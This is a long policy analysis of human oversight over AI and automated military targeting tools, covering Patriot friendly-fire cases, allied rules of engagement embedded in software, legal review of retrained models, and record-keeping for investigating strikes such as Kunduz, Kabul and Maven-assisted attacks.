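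Later that week, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The radar belonged to another Patriot battery, and the missile destroyed it without hurting anyone. Pilots have long treated a radar lock as a sign of hostile intent. This lock was real, but friendly forces were operating the radar.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 Hornet, after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The battery had kept its launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. When the false missile appeared, the battalion ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The officers at battalion thought they were preparing for a decision, but someone had earlier set the system to automatic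 mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to engage.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. The system had done well against its intended targets, engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a classifier that rarely made mistakes would have misidentified some friendly aircraft. The panel described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but the panel recommended more operator involvement and control for conflicts like this one, in which friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

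Requiring human approval would not alone have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew approved the launch. Narrower criteria, a working link to the battalion, or a half-minute delay might have saved it.

### When an ally built the tool

The Tornado's crew died under another country's rules of engagement. AI targeting tools add to this problem because an officer using one may be applying an ally's rules without knowing what they are.

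The Cove describes such a case from the point of view of an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters. At 2.47 a.m., a model supplied by an ally recommends a strike, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, has spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 seconds for advice from the Australian legal officer. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" After the legal officer answers, the commander puts one improvised question to the allied cell and then authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

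In practice, according to the article, Australian commanders working with allies follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. The published policies are worded similarly. The United States calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for appropriate "judgment and care". An officer can't tell from any of these phrases what assumptions are behind a 0.94 on the screen.

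The differences that matter are in the settings and the training data. The United States holds that property which sustains an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, can be a lawful target, but many of its allies reject this. If developers trained a model on targets that American lawyers had approved, it might recommend a fuel depot that an Australian could not lawfully attack, and the score would not indicate this. A tool can also include its maker's limit on the age of intelligence, or a broader definition of hostile intent than its user's. In any of these cases, every fact in the recommendation could be right even though the strike is forbidden to the person approving it.

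Coalitions have a procedure for such conflicts. Many countries post a "red card holder" to the joint headquarters, an officer who can refuse a mission for their own country's forces. Pilots can also refuse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian fighter pilots broke off some attacks because what they saw at the target didn't match the briefing. The procedure works if the red card holder can see which rule is at issue. If a human ally proposes bombing a depot and explains that it funds the enemy, an Australian red card holder will recognise the problem at once.

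The Cove proposes that legal officers ask five questions, one of which is whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, regardless of the standard in the tool. That is the right question, but an officer with 30 seconds would have only six for each of the five. The article also suggests flagging recommendations that come from an ally's tool and requiring a second authority to approve those above some threshold, which would help when the strike can be delayed.

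Before the deployment, Australian lawyers could review the ally's target categories, mark those that Australian rules exclude, and have the software block targets in those categories or refer them to a senior officer. If the ally refuses to disclose the categories, Australia could accept only the tool's observations, such as "fuel lorries arrived at 2.10", and have its own staff decide what Australian rules permit in response. That would be slower, but officers can make little use of the red card if they can't tell when it applies.

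### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, but it has not released the text. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that Bloomberg reported the change in June after seeing internal documents, and that the new version opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

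The phrase that drew the most attention is "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which the doctrine reportedly treats as a step beyond keeping a human in the loop. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, takes this to mean that people will monitor strikes that AI has started. That may be correct, but "actions" could also mean redirecting a surveillance drone or opening a target folder. Without the surrounding text, outsiders cannot tell whether the doctrine gives the monitor a veto over attacks or only over lesser actions like these. According to the same account, the doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

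American leaders have promised something stricter. Good Morning America (2026) reported that President Trump told *Time* magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The official attributed this assurance to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. But an autonomous weapon picks its own targets once activated, so the assurance holds for such a weapon only if activating it counts as being in the loop.

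Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", and the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive listed breakdowns in human-machine interaction among the causes of such failures. Both Patriot shootdowns were unintended engagements that involved breakdowns of this kind.

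The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The new version is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without specifying what should change in the directive. Its passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention targeting. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person with only a veto would satisfy that definition, even if they corrected the system only after it had fired the first missile.

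It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Five days later, Wondrasek still described the 2023 version of the directive as current, and NPR's late October report on the Pentagon's AI guidelines does not mention a replacement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions but keeping their basic structure, since people already disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

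Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from "targeting recommendations" by decision-support software. The directive covers weapons, so much of that software falls outside it. CNN reported that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process commanders may use AI. A Senate bill would partly fill this gap by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what that judgement would involve. If Congress leaves it undefined, a headquarters could probably comply by giving someone a stop button.

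### Standing orders and air-defence modes

Defenders of these changes can reply that a commander who sets a threshold for a targeting program is doing nothing new, because commanders have always made choices in advance. Sentries have standing orders. Air-defence crews work under one of three settings that their commander selects for the day. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. By choosing the setting, the commander decides in advance whether crews may fire at an aircraft they cannot identify. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

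Authority can be exercised in advance. A captain who switches on the ship's missile defences is still in command. But a standing order to a sentry has unwritten exceptions. A sentry ordered to shoot anyone who climbs the fence will usually not shoot a six-year-old fetching a ball, and the officer who gave the order was relying on that. A program applies the order as written, so its author has to anticipate such cases.

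Automatic missile defence avoids most of this because hardly anything harmless flies at a ship just above the waves at twice the speed of sound. The captain can also see or clear the surrounding sea, the gun reaches only a mile or so, and waiting for approval could sink the ship. Even so, in 1996 an officer on a Japanese destroyer gave the order to fire too early, and the ship's automatic gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen survived.

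American policy has treated the precedent narrowly. The 2023 directive exempts certain automatic defences from its special review by senior officials, mainly those that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise these systems, and they may target only equipment, never people. Congress has also enacted a provision on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

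A commander's advance decision therefore counts as the choice of a person with authority only if the system recognises its targets by features that innocent people and objects in the area seldom share. The commander must also hold the authority for everything the setting allows, and the setting must lapse when the area or the enemy changes. The crew need to know what the machine will do next without a further order, which the battalion near Karbala did not know. Doing nothing should lead to an attack only when delay would probably cost lives.

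An air-defence battery under missile attack can meet these conditions, although the Patriot batteries of 2003 met few of them. They are much harder to meet with software that nominates buildings in a city as targets. A missile store and a furniture warehouse can have the same roof, lorries and loading dock, and an officer can usually take another hour to tell them apart without losing the chance to strike.

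## Legal review and testing of tools that change after approval

A commander who sets limits for a targeting program in advance relies on what lawyers and testers learned about it, sometimes years earlier. Their findings are useful only if the program still behaves as it did when they examined it. A bomb normally behaves the same way after approval, but software that its supplier retrains every month may not.

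### What a weapons review examines

Article 36, the treaty rule on weapons reviews, doesn't specify how states should conduct them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) sets out the usual steps. Reviewers first look for a rule that bans or restricts the particular weapon. If they find none, they test the weapon against general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They consider its normal or expected use, not possible misuse.

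Legal reviews often end in conditional approval. Buchan imagines an armed, uncrewed vehicle that accurately distinguishes soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse in a storm on rough terrain. A reviewer could approve it only for the conditions in which it is accurate, and commanders could then write those limits into the rules of engagement.

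This method relies on a tool behaving the same way after approval as it did in testing. Tests on a few dozen bombs are good evidence about thousands more from the same production line, and a bomb's blast radius doesn't change in a new theatre. But an update can change the vehicle's limits. If the update improves performance in storms but makes the vehicle worse at recognising civilians in bright sunlight, the written conditions will still allow the vehicle to operate in sunlight, where it has become dangerous.

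Armed forces already retest people after approving them. A military pilot qualifies on a particular type of aircraft, takes periodic check flights, and trains again when the aircraft or the procedures change substantially. Software is in one way easier to retest, because testers can run a program on thousands of stored images overnight and the result holds for every identical copy in the same setup, whereas an examiner has to assess each pilot separately. But there is good reason to retest software more often, since one update can alter a model's answers about every warehouse in a city, while a pilot's skills seldom change overnight. The people using the software may also need retraining after an update, because they have learned the old version's weaknesses.

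### How an approval goes out of date

Retraining can improve a model's average accuracy while making it worse at the task that matters. Suppose testers use 9,000 pictures of vehicles and 1,000 of buildings. The approved version misclassifies 5 percent of each, for 500 errors in total. The retrained version misclassifies 2 percent of the vehicles and 12 percent of the buildings, for 300. The supplier can truthfully announce that accuracy has risen from 95 to 97 percent, although the error rate on buildings has more than doubled.

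A new data source can change the output without any change to the model. Suppose a command connects the software to a feed of mobile phone locations, and 40 phones near the warehouse at night raise the warehouse's score. The version number is the same, but the lawyers approved the program when it used satellite images. The feed also raises a new legal question about privacy. Buchan notes that an Article 36 review covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law, and that mass surveillance in wartime raises unsettled privacy questions.

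Replacing a tool's supplier disrupts its approval most. Maven faced such a change when the Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic's Claude. According to The Cove, the US government terminated Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February 2026. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay on 8 April.

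None of those rulings could show whether a replacement model was fit for the same work. If testers had found that the old model rarely left a nearby hospital out of its summary of a target folder, that would be no evidence about another company's model, even if the new model appeared in the same window. Nor can a government settle the question with the new supplier's assurances. Buchan quotes ICRC guidance that a state buying a weapon must do its own review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's or another government's view of its legality.

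### Does decision-support software need a review at all?

Article 36 applies to decision-support software only if the software is a weapon, means or method of warfare. Buchan adopts a common definition of "means" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He concludes that Lavender and the Gospel qualify because they help staff find targets, even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify.

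The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska proposes four criteria, which Trabucco and Larsen summarise: whether the system could make it harder for a state to obey the law of war, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it gives commanders intelligence they can act on, and whether it contributes to harm on the battlefield. A program that labels a warehouse as a missile store and ranks the aircraft that could bomb it would probably meet all four. In a 2022 post for the ICRC, Klonowska also argued that the scope of Article 36 had already widened to include cyber tools that turn passively collected information into active disruption.

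Article 36 covers both means and methods of warfare, so it makes little difference which label targeting software gets. The legal scholar Damian Copeland has written about AI as a method of warfare, and Buchan cites work by Copeland and two colleagues to support treating targeting software as a means. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC classes software built into a weapon platform as a means and software that influences how forces use weapons as a method. But Blanchard and Bruun consider the question unsettled, especially for components such as critical software, and say that states and experts have yet to address it systematically.

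The United States takes a narrower approach. Its policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, and a US Army definition limits a weapon system to components that directly cause injury or damage. Under that definition, a program that ranks targets would probably not require review.

If targeting software falls under Article 36, more than 170 states have a duty to examine it before use and, on Buchan's reading, again after any material change. The duty would not guarantee much in practice, because fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct weapons reviews, and they mostly do so in secret. If the software falls outside Article 36, the officer must still verify the warehouse, but the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to examine the tool beforehand or record where it works badly. The officer may then have only minutes to judge weaknesses in the tool that a lawyer could have had months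 to examine.

Trabucco and Larsen think Klonowska overlooks another safeguard, the demanding procurement and testing that new systems already go through. They say states could also add a legal review designed for AI that isn't a weapon. Their reply is good if procurement rules require retesting when the software changes.

### What the American software rules require

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They imagined a program that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and followed it through the planning stage to see what the rules required buyers to write, decide and approve. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

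Guidance counted as "explicit" if it gave buyers a direct instruction, role or trigger, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if it offered nothing useful. For the targeting program, testing was the only one of five areas rated explicit, and that rating depended on supplementary guidance. Data, human oversight, management after delivery, and security and traceability were all rated partial.

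Human oversight fell short even though the Pentagon has published a lot about responsible AI. The pathway doesn't require a plan for oversight, and at no point must someone check that operators can supervise, override or disengage the system. A program office could therefore agree with every principle and begin development without showing that operators will be able to stop the system. The flight planner needed less oversight because its users could check a route against known fuel, weight and weather data.

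Lugo and Davis found support for contract terms on updates, covering monitoring, returning to an earlier version, and performance standards for new versions. But they did not find a clear threshold for retraining or reauthorising a model whose performance had declined. They warn that staff may treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software update.

The ratings are one person's judgement, since only one of the two authors had the acquisition experience to do the coding. The study covers an imaginary program and stops at the planning stage, using documents collected in November 2025. It can't show that any real program skipped a check, and a capable office could add the missing triggers itself. But it weakens Trabucco and Larsen's reply as it applies to the United States, because the safeguard they rely on depends partly on local staff knowing what to ask for.

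### Australia and Britain

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) makes a named official accountable for each AI system at each stage of its life. Before the system passes from the buyers to the unit that will use it, the outgoing official must explain its risks, limitations and controls. The buyers and the unit must also document the transfer. This should help a laboratory's warning about poor performance on buildings reach the headquarters.

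The policy is less specific about when a tool needs a new legal review. Staff must seek legal advice as early as possible, and "throughout the technology life cycle", on whether and at what stages AI "in a weapon system" needs an Article 36 review. The policy does not list the changes that should prompt them to seek advice again, or make clear whether a program that only recommends targets is part of a weapon system. The Cove has asked the department to publish when decision-support software already in service should be reviewed again.

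Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). UK Defence Journal reported that each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer overseeing compliance. Assurance is the evidence that a system is safe and works as intended, and the law firm Burges Salmon describes the ministry's approach to it as a cycle of continuous review. Related guidance calls for a "system card" covering the whole system and its environment, because a description of the model alone can miss important risks. If someone updated the card, it could show the new phone feed in the warehouse example.

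In a separate 2016 statement on weapon reviews, which Buchan cites, Britain also promised further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. This is much clearer than the Australian wording, but it applies to weapon reviews, so its value for targeting software depends on the unresolved argument about means and methods. Read literally, it could also require legal review of a great many trivial updates.

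### A rule for fresh review

Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Lawyers should review network-defence software again if it gains the ability to attack an enemy's network, but they needn't review a drone again if engineers make it lighter to save fuel. Others, including Copeland, favour review throughout a system's life, and Australia's 2024 guide adopts that approach for autonomous weapons. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* similarly argues for repeated assessment, because many faults come to light only after they have caused harm.

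Material change is a sensible legal test, but it is hard to apply to a retrained model. Nobody can know whether the update in the earlier example is material until they have tested it on buildings. A workable rule would therefore require testing after every update, and legal review when the change or the test results justify it.

| Change since approval | Testing | Legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Repeat the tests, with separate results for buildings, vehicles and people | If any error rate exceeds the limit in the approval |
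| New data source | Test the whole system with the new source | If the source raises a new legal question or breaks a condition of the approval |
| New supplier | Repeat all the original tests | Always |
| New task or type of location | Test in matching conditions | Always |
| New screen layout | Try it with users | If it hides information the approval relied on |

Testers should compare each update with the version that the lawyers approved, not with the previous update. Otherwise, a supplier could raise the false-alarm rate by one percentage point in each of five updates without crossing a two-point limit. The government should also keep its own test cases private so that the supplier can't train the model on them. The approval also needs an expiry date, because a city can change even if the software doesn't.

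Using overnight tests to choose which updates need legal review could save a lot of time. Suppose a supplier sends an update every week and each review takes 15 working days. Reviewing all 52 updates from one year would take a single team 780 working days, or about three years. If the tests flagged one update in ten, the team would have about five reviews a year, which would take 75 working days.

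Even a day's delay for review can be too long if the enemy starts disguising missile launchers as ambulances, or staff discover that the model labels schools as barracks, because a known fault stays in use in the meantime. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) mention the related question of how Britain's process for urgent military purchases might need to change for AI.

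Staff can deal with the school error immediately by switching off building recommendations or blocking every school on the no-strike list. Neither step requires trusting a new model. An update that adds targets, such as one that flags some ambulances as launchers, deserves more caution because ambulances are protected. A commander could allow it for 72 hours if staff confirm each target from an independent source. The permission would lapse unless the tests and any legal review were complete by then. Without a firm end date, a force under pressure would have strong reason to keep renewing the exception.

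The force can also return to the last approved version, but only if that version is still available. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers may have withdrawn it, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available. The force also needs a way to work without the model in case the supplier leaves.

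## Investigating a strike after the fact

The claim that accountability rules carry over depends on investigators being able to reconstruct a decision afterwards. Armed forces designed their inquiries around people who can describe what they saw and why they acted, supported by whatever the equipment recorded. If a supplier has withdrawn the version of a targeting model that an officer used, investigators cannot run it again to check what the officer saw.

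### From a report of harm to an assessment

Two kinds of inquiry could follow the strike on the furniture warehouse. A civilian-harm assessment establishes whether a strike harmed civilians and how. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets out the American procedure for these assessments. A command investigation, a form of administrative investigation, looks into possible misconduct and anything else the assessment leaves open.

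A command has to start an assessment promptly when it learns that an American operation may have killed or injured civilians. It might learn this from a crew that noticed people in the yard, or from a video posted by a neighbour. If a strike damaged only buildings, an assessment follows only if the damage meets the regional commander's criteria, which might include hospitals but not warehouses.

A small cell in the regional command collects the reports. It needs the date, time and place; some sign of death, injury or damage; and some reason to think American forces were responsible. None of these items is about how those forces chose the target.

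Staff then compare the report with others and with records of American operations, allowing for witnesses who have the time or place slightly wrong. If they find no matching operation, they can recommend closing the case. An incomplete military log could therefore lead them to dismiss a neighbour's accurate report.

If there is a match, people who took no direct part in the strike carry out the full assessment. They consider all reasonably available information, including intelligence, social media and reports from aid groups, and should interview witnesses where practicable. They assess whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Under the Department of Defense's generous definition, this standard is met if there is reason to believe the strike killed civilians and no stronger reason to believe it didn't. Staff don't need imagery to meet the standard.

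The report on a strike includes an estimate of how many people were killed and injured, an explanation of how the harm came about, and suggested lessons. The commander or a delegate approves it, and the case reopens if new information could change the result. Finding that a strike killed people does not establish that anyone broke the law. If staff find credible signs of a violation of the law of war, they report it up the chain of command. If they find that a crime caused the harm, they stop, preserve the evidence and call in criminal investigators.

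### The command investigation

In the US Army, the investigating officer receives written questions to investigate, takes advice from a lawyer and collects sworn statements. Anyone suspected of an offence can refuse to answer. The findings need to be supported only by the greater weight of the evidence, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The findings then go through another legal review before they reach the commander.

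In the warehouse case, the investigator would ask the analyst why the old database entry seemed reliable, the approving officer what they had asked about it, and the crew what they saw at the loading dock. The investigator could then check these answers against each other and against the target folder and aircraft video. People forget things and protect themselves, but the investigator can ask them follow-up questions.

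The public sees little of this. The Pentagon sends Congress an annual report on civilian casualties and is supposed to publish what it can release, but it doesn't routinely publish whole investigation files. The latest report accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The Pentagon's report leaked to the press before it was available online.

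The Pentagon also has fewer staff to do this work than when it wrote the procedure. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the civilian-protection programme in 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The policy remains intact on paper, according to Just Security, and *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that a partial restoration is possible.

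### Vincennes, Kunduz and Kabul

The inquiry into the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is the best example of recorded data correcting human testimony. The crew had reported that the airliner was descending and sending a military identification signal, but the ship's tapes showed that it was not descending and was sending only a civilian signal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought an operator had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft at the airport the airliner had left.

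The tapes did not show why trained people had misread a working display. Fogarty's team relied on interviews to explain this, and concluded that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. The crew were expecting an attack and interpreted what they saw to match. A proposal to censure the officer coordinating the ship's air defence was not adopted. Good data didn't guarantee a full public account either. American officials first said the ship had been in international waters, and the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not acknowledge until 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

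In October 2015 an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to attack a government building some 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates they received pointed their sensors at an open field, so they looked for a building that fitted a spoken description and settled on the hospital. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and a broken satellite link kept them from sending video to headquarters.

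Investigators interviewed more than 65 people and assembled a file of about 3,000 pages, which the military released with redactions. They found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but the military said this was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures, including suspension, removal from command and reprimands, but nobody went on trial. The charity asked for an independent international inquiry, but the American and Afghan governments never consented to one.

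In the third case, the first official account was false. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone crew killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Staff had followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours and mistaken his water containers for explosives. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". Reporters for the *New York Times* interviewed relatives and colleagues and found security-camera footage of Ahmadi filling the containers with water. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after the newspaper published their findings.

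The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law. The drone video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the strike, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. The Pentagon did not discipline anyone.

The three attacks killed 342 people, and no American stood trial for any of them. The inquiries were much better at explaining the mistakes than at imposing consequences. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, warns against assuming that AI will disrupt a working system, because the present one is "deeply imperfect". Even if AI-assisted strikes are no harder to investigate than earlier ones, accountability for them could still be weak.

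These cases were also unusually well investigated. In April 2018 an American drone strike near the Somali town of El Buur killed a woman named Luul and her daughter Mariam. The military's inquiry accepted that a woman and a child had died but found that staff had followed standard procedures, according to an Intercept investigation republished by Sahan Journal. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* reports that relatives a reporter later met had never seen the inquiry's report and were still waiting for the Pentagon to contact them.

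US Africa Command, which ran that strike, maintained in 2020 that Luul and Mariam were the only civilian casualties of hundreds of airstrikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. But according to The Intercept (2020), its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. Assessments that rely on witnesses work badly if nobody interviews them, and none of the 150 people Amnesty International interviewed about strikes in Somalia had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about the attacks (The Intercept (2019)).

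### A strike that may or may not have used AI

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that computer vision had helped identify targets for the strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night, and Airwars identified that civilian as al-Rawi.

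Journalists then asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson also wrote that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

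If nobody recorded where AI was used, investigators may be unable to tell whether it contributed to a strike. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. An investigator who isn't told about the software has no reason to ask for its output. The investigator may then conclude that an analyst misread an image, when the analyst had actually accepted the software's incorrect label. The software may still be mislabeling other buildings in the same way.

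Intelligence products made with AI can be labelled. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard disclosure for them, according to its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. But an analyst can easily lose the label by copying only the warehouse's coordinates from an image into the target folder, which then looks like the work of a person.

### Why running the software again may not help

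Suppose the investigator learns that a model recommended the warehouse, and enters the coordinates again. The output is now "commercial storage, 0.71", but on the day of the strike it was "missile storage, 0.94". The supplier may have retrained the model, somebody may have corrected the database after the strike, or the program may be using newer photographs. A language model can also give a different answer when nothing has changed, because it usually picks its words partly at random.

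To repeat the software's original run, an investigator needs the original model, settings and data, and for many language models the random choices as well. A matching answer wouldn't show that the officer had that answer on the screen, or what the software had filtered out. The investigator also needs a record of what the screen showed at the time to find out what the officer knew.

The supplier may hold some of the evidence, such as an earlier version of the model, the server logs and the engineers' notes on a fault they fixed. An Army investigating officer can require soldiers to cooperate, within the limits of their right to silence, but generally can't compel a company's engineers to give evidence. The company may also want to protect trade secrets or avoid blame.

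A contract that keeps old versions available could solve much of this if it also required the supplier to preserve its records and make engineers available when someone reports harm. These duties need to last for years. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence almost twelve months after the strike, and the public questions about AI came a year after that. A supplier that deletes logs after 90 days would have had none left from the strike by either date.

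### A minimum record

No single item would be enough to reconstruct the warehouse decision. An investigator would need at least the following:

| What the force keeps | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| The strike's reference number, attached to every AI product that contributed | Whether staff used AI, and at which steps |
| Model version, instructions and settings, including thresholds and filters | Whether this was the approved version, used within its limits |
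| The input data as it stood that day, with dates and sources | Whether the error began in the data or in the model |
| The full output, including lower-ranked and discarded options | What the software left out |
| The screen shown to each user | What each person could have known |
| Times, edits, objections and approvals, by named user | How long each person had, and who overrode whom |
| The officer's reason, in a sentence, and the other evidence consulted | Why the officer approved the strike |
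| The rules of engagement and delegations in force | Whether the officer had the authority |

The force should keep a copy of the strike records where neither the AI system's supplier nor the unit that made the strike can alter it. It should also keep records of the recommendations the unit rejected, since an investigator may need to know whether the unit ever turned any down.

Storage is a weak objection to keeping these records. If each record took 50 megabytes, a headquarters processing 5,000 targets a day would produce 250 gigabytes a day, or about 91 terabytes a year. Video would take more space, though the record could point to an existing archive. Writing the reasons is a greater burden. At 30 seconds each, 20 reviewers would need 25 minutes apiece to write 1,000 of them. Enemy spies would also want the archive, so the force would have to restrict access to it without shutting out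 investigators.

With a record like this, an AI-assisted decision could be easier to examine than a human one. The log might show that the analyst had the warehouse file open for eleven seconds, even if the analyst remembers it differently. Investigators could also run the archived model with the old database entry removed. If the score fell from 0.94 to 0.30, that would be good evidence that the entry led to the recommendation. They can't test a human judgement this way, because an analyst can't forget one piece of information and decide again. They could also search for every other target that relied on the same entry and take those targets off the list the same day.

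These records don't show what a person was thinking. A file can stay open for ten minutes while the officer is on the phone, and staff who know they are being timed may leave files open longer. Fogarty needed the crew's testimony as well as the tapes, and an investigator of an AI-assisted strike would still have to interview the officer.

### Barisha and the Somalia figures

American forces used Maven in combat years before outsiders could ask about it. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends through the Syrian village of Barisha, about 300 metres from the compound. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa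 Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after reporting by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by Katrina Manson.

If the software only detected a vehicle, it was correct, and the mistake was treating the people inside as a threat. If it also marked the vehicle as hostile or ranked it as urgent, it contributed to that mistake. Investigators can't tell which happened from the published accounts, but they could from a copy of what the screen displayed.

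The same investigation looked at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars counts alleged American strikes and the civilians reportedly killed in them, and Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

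| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 come from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike. The higher toll is less certain, because with so few strikes, the change from one in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

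A tool for finding targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but the government had also changed the rules. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. The looser rules covered roughly the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so they could account for much of the rise even if Maven had no effect.

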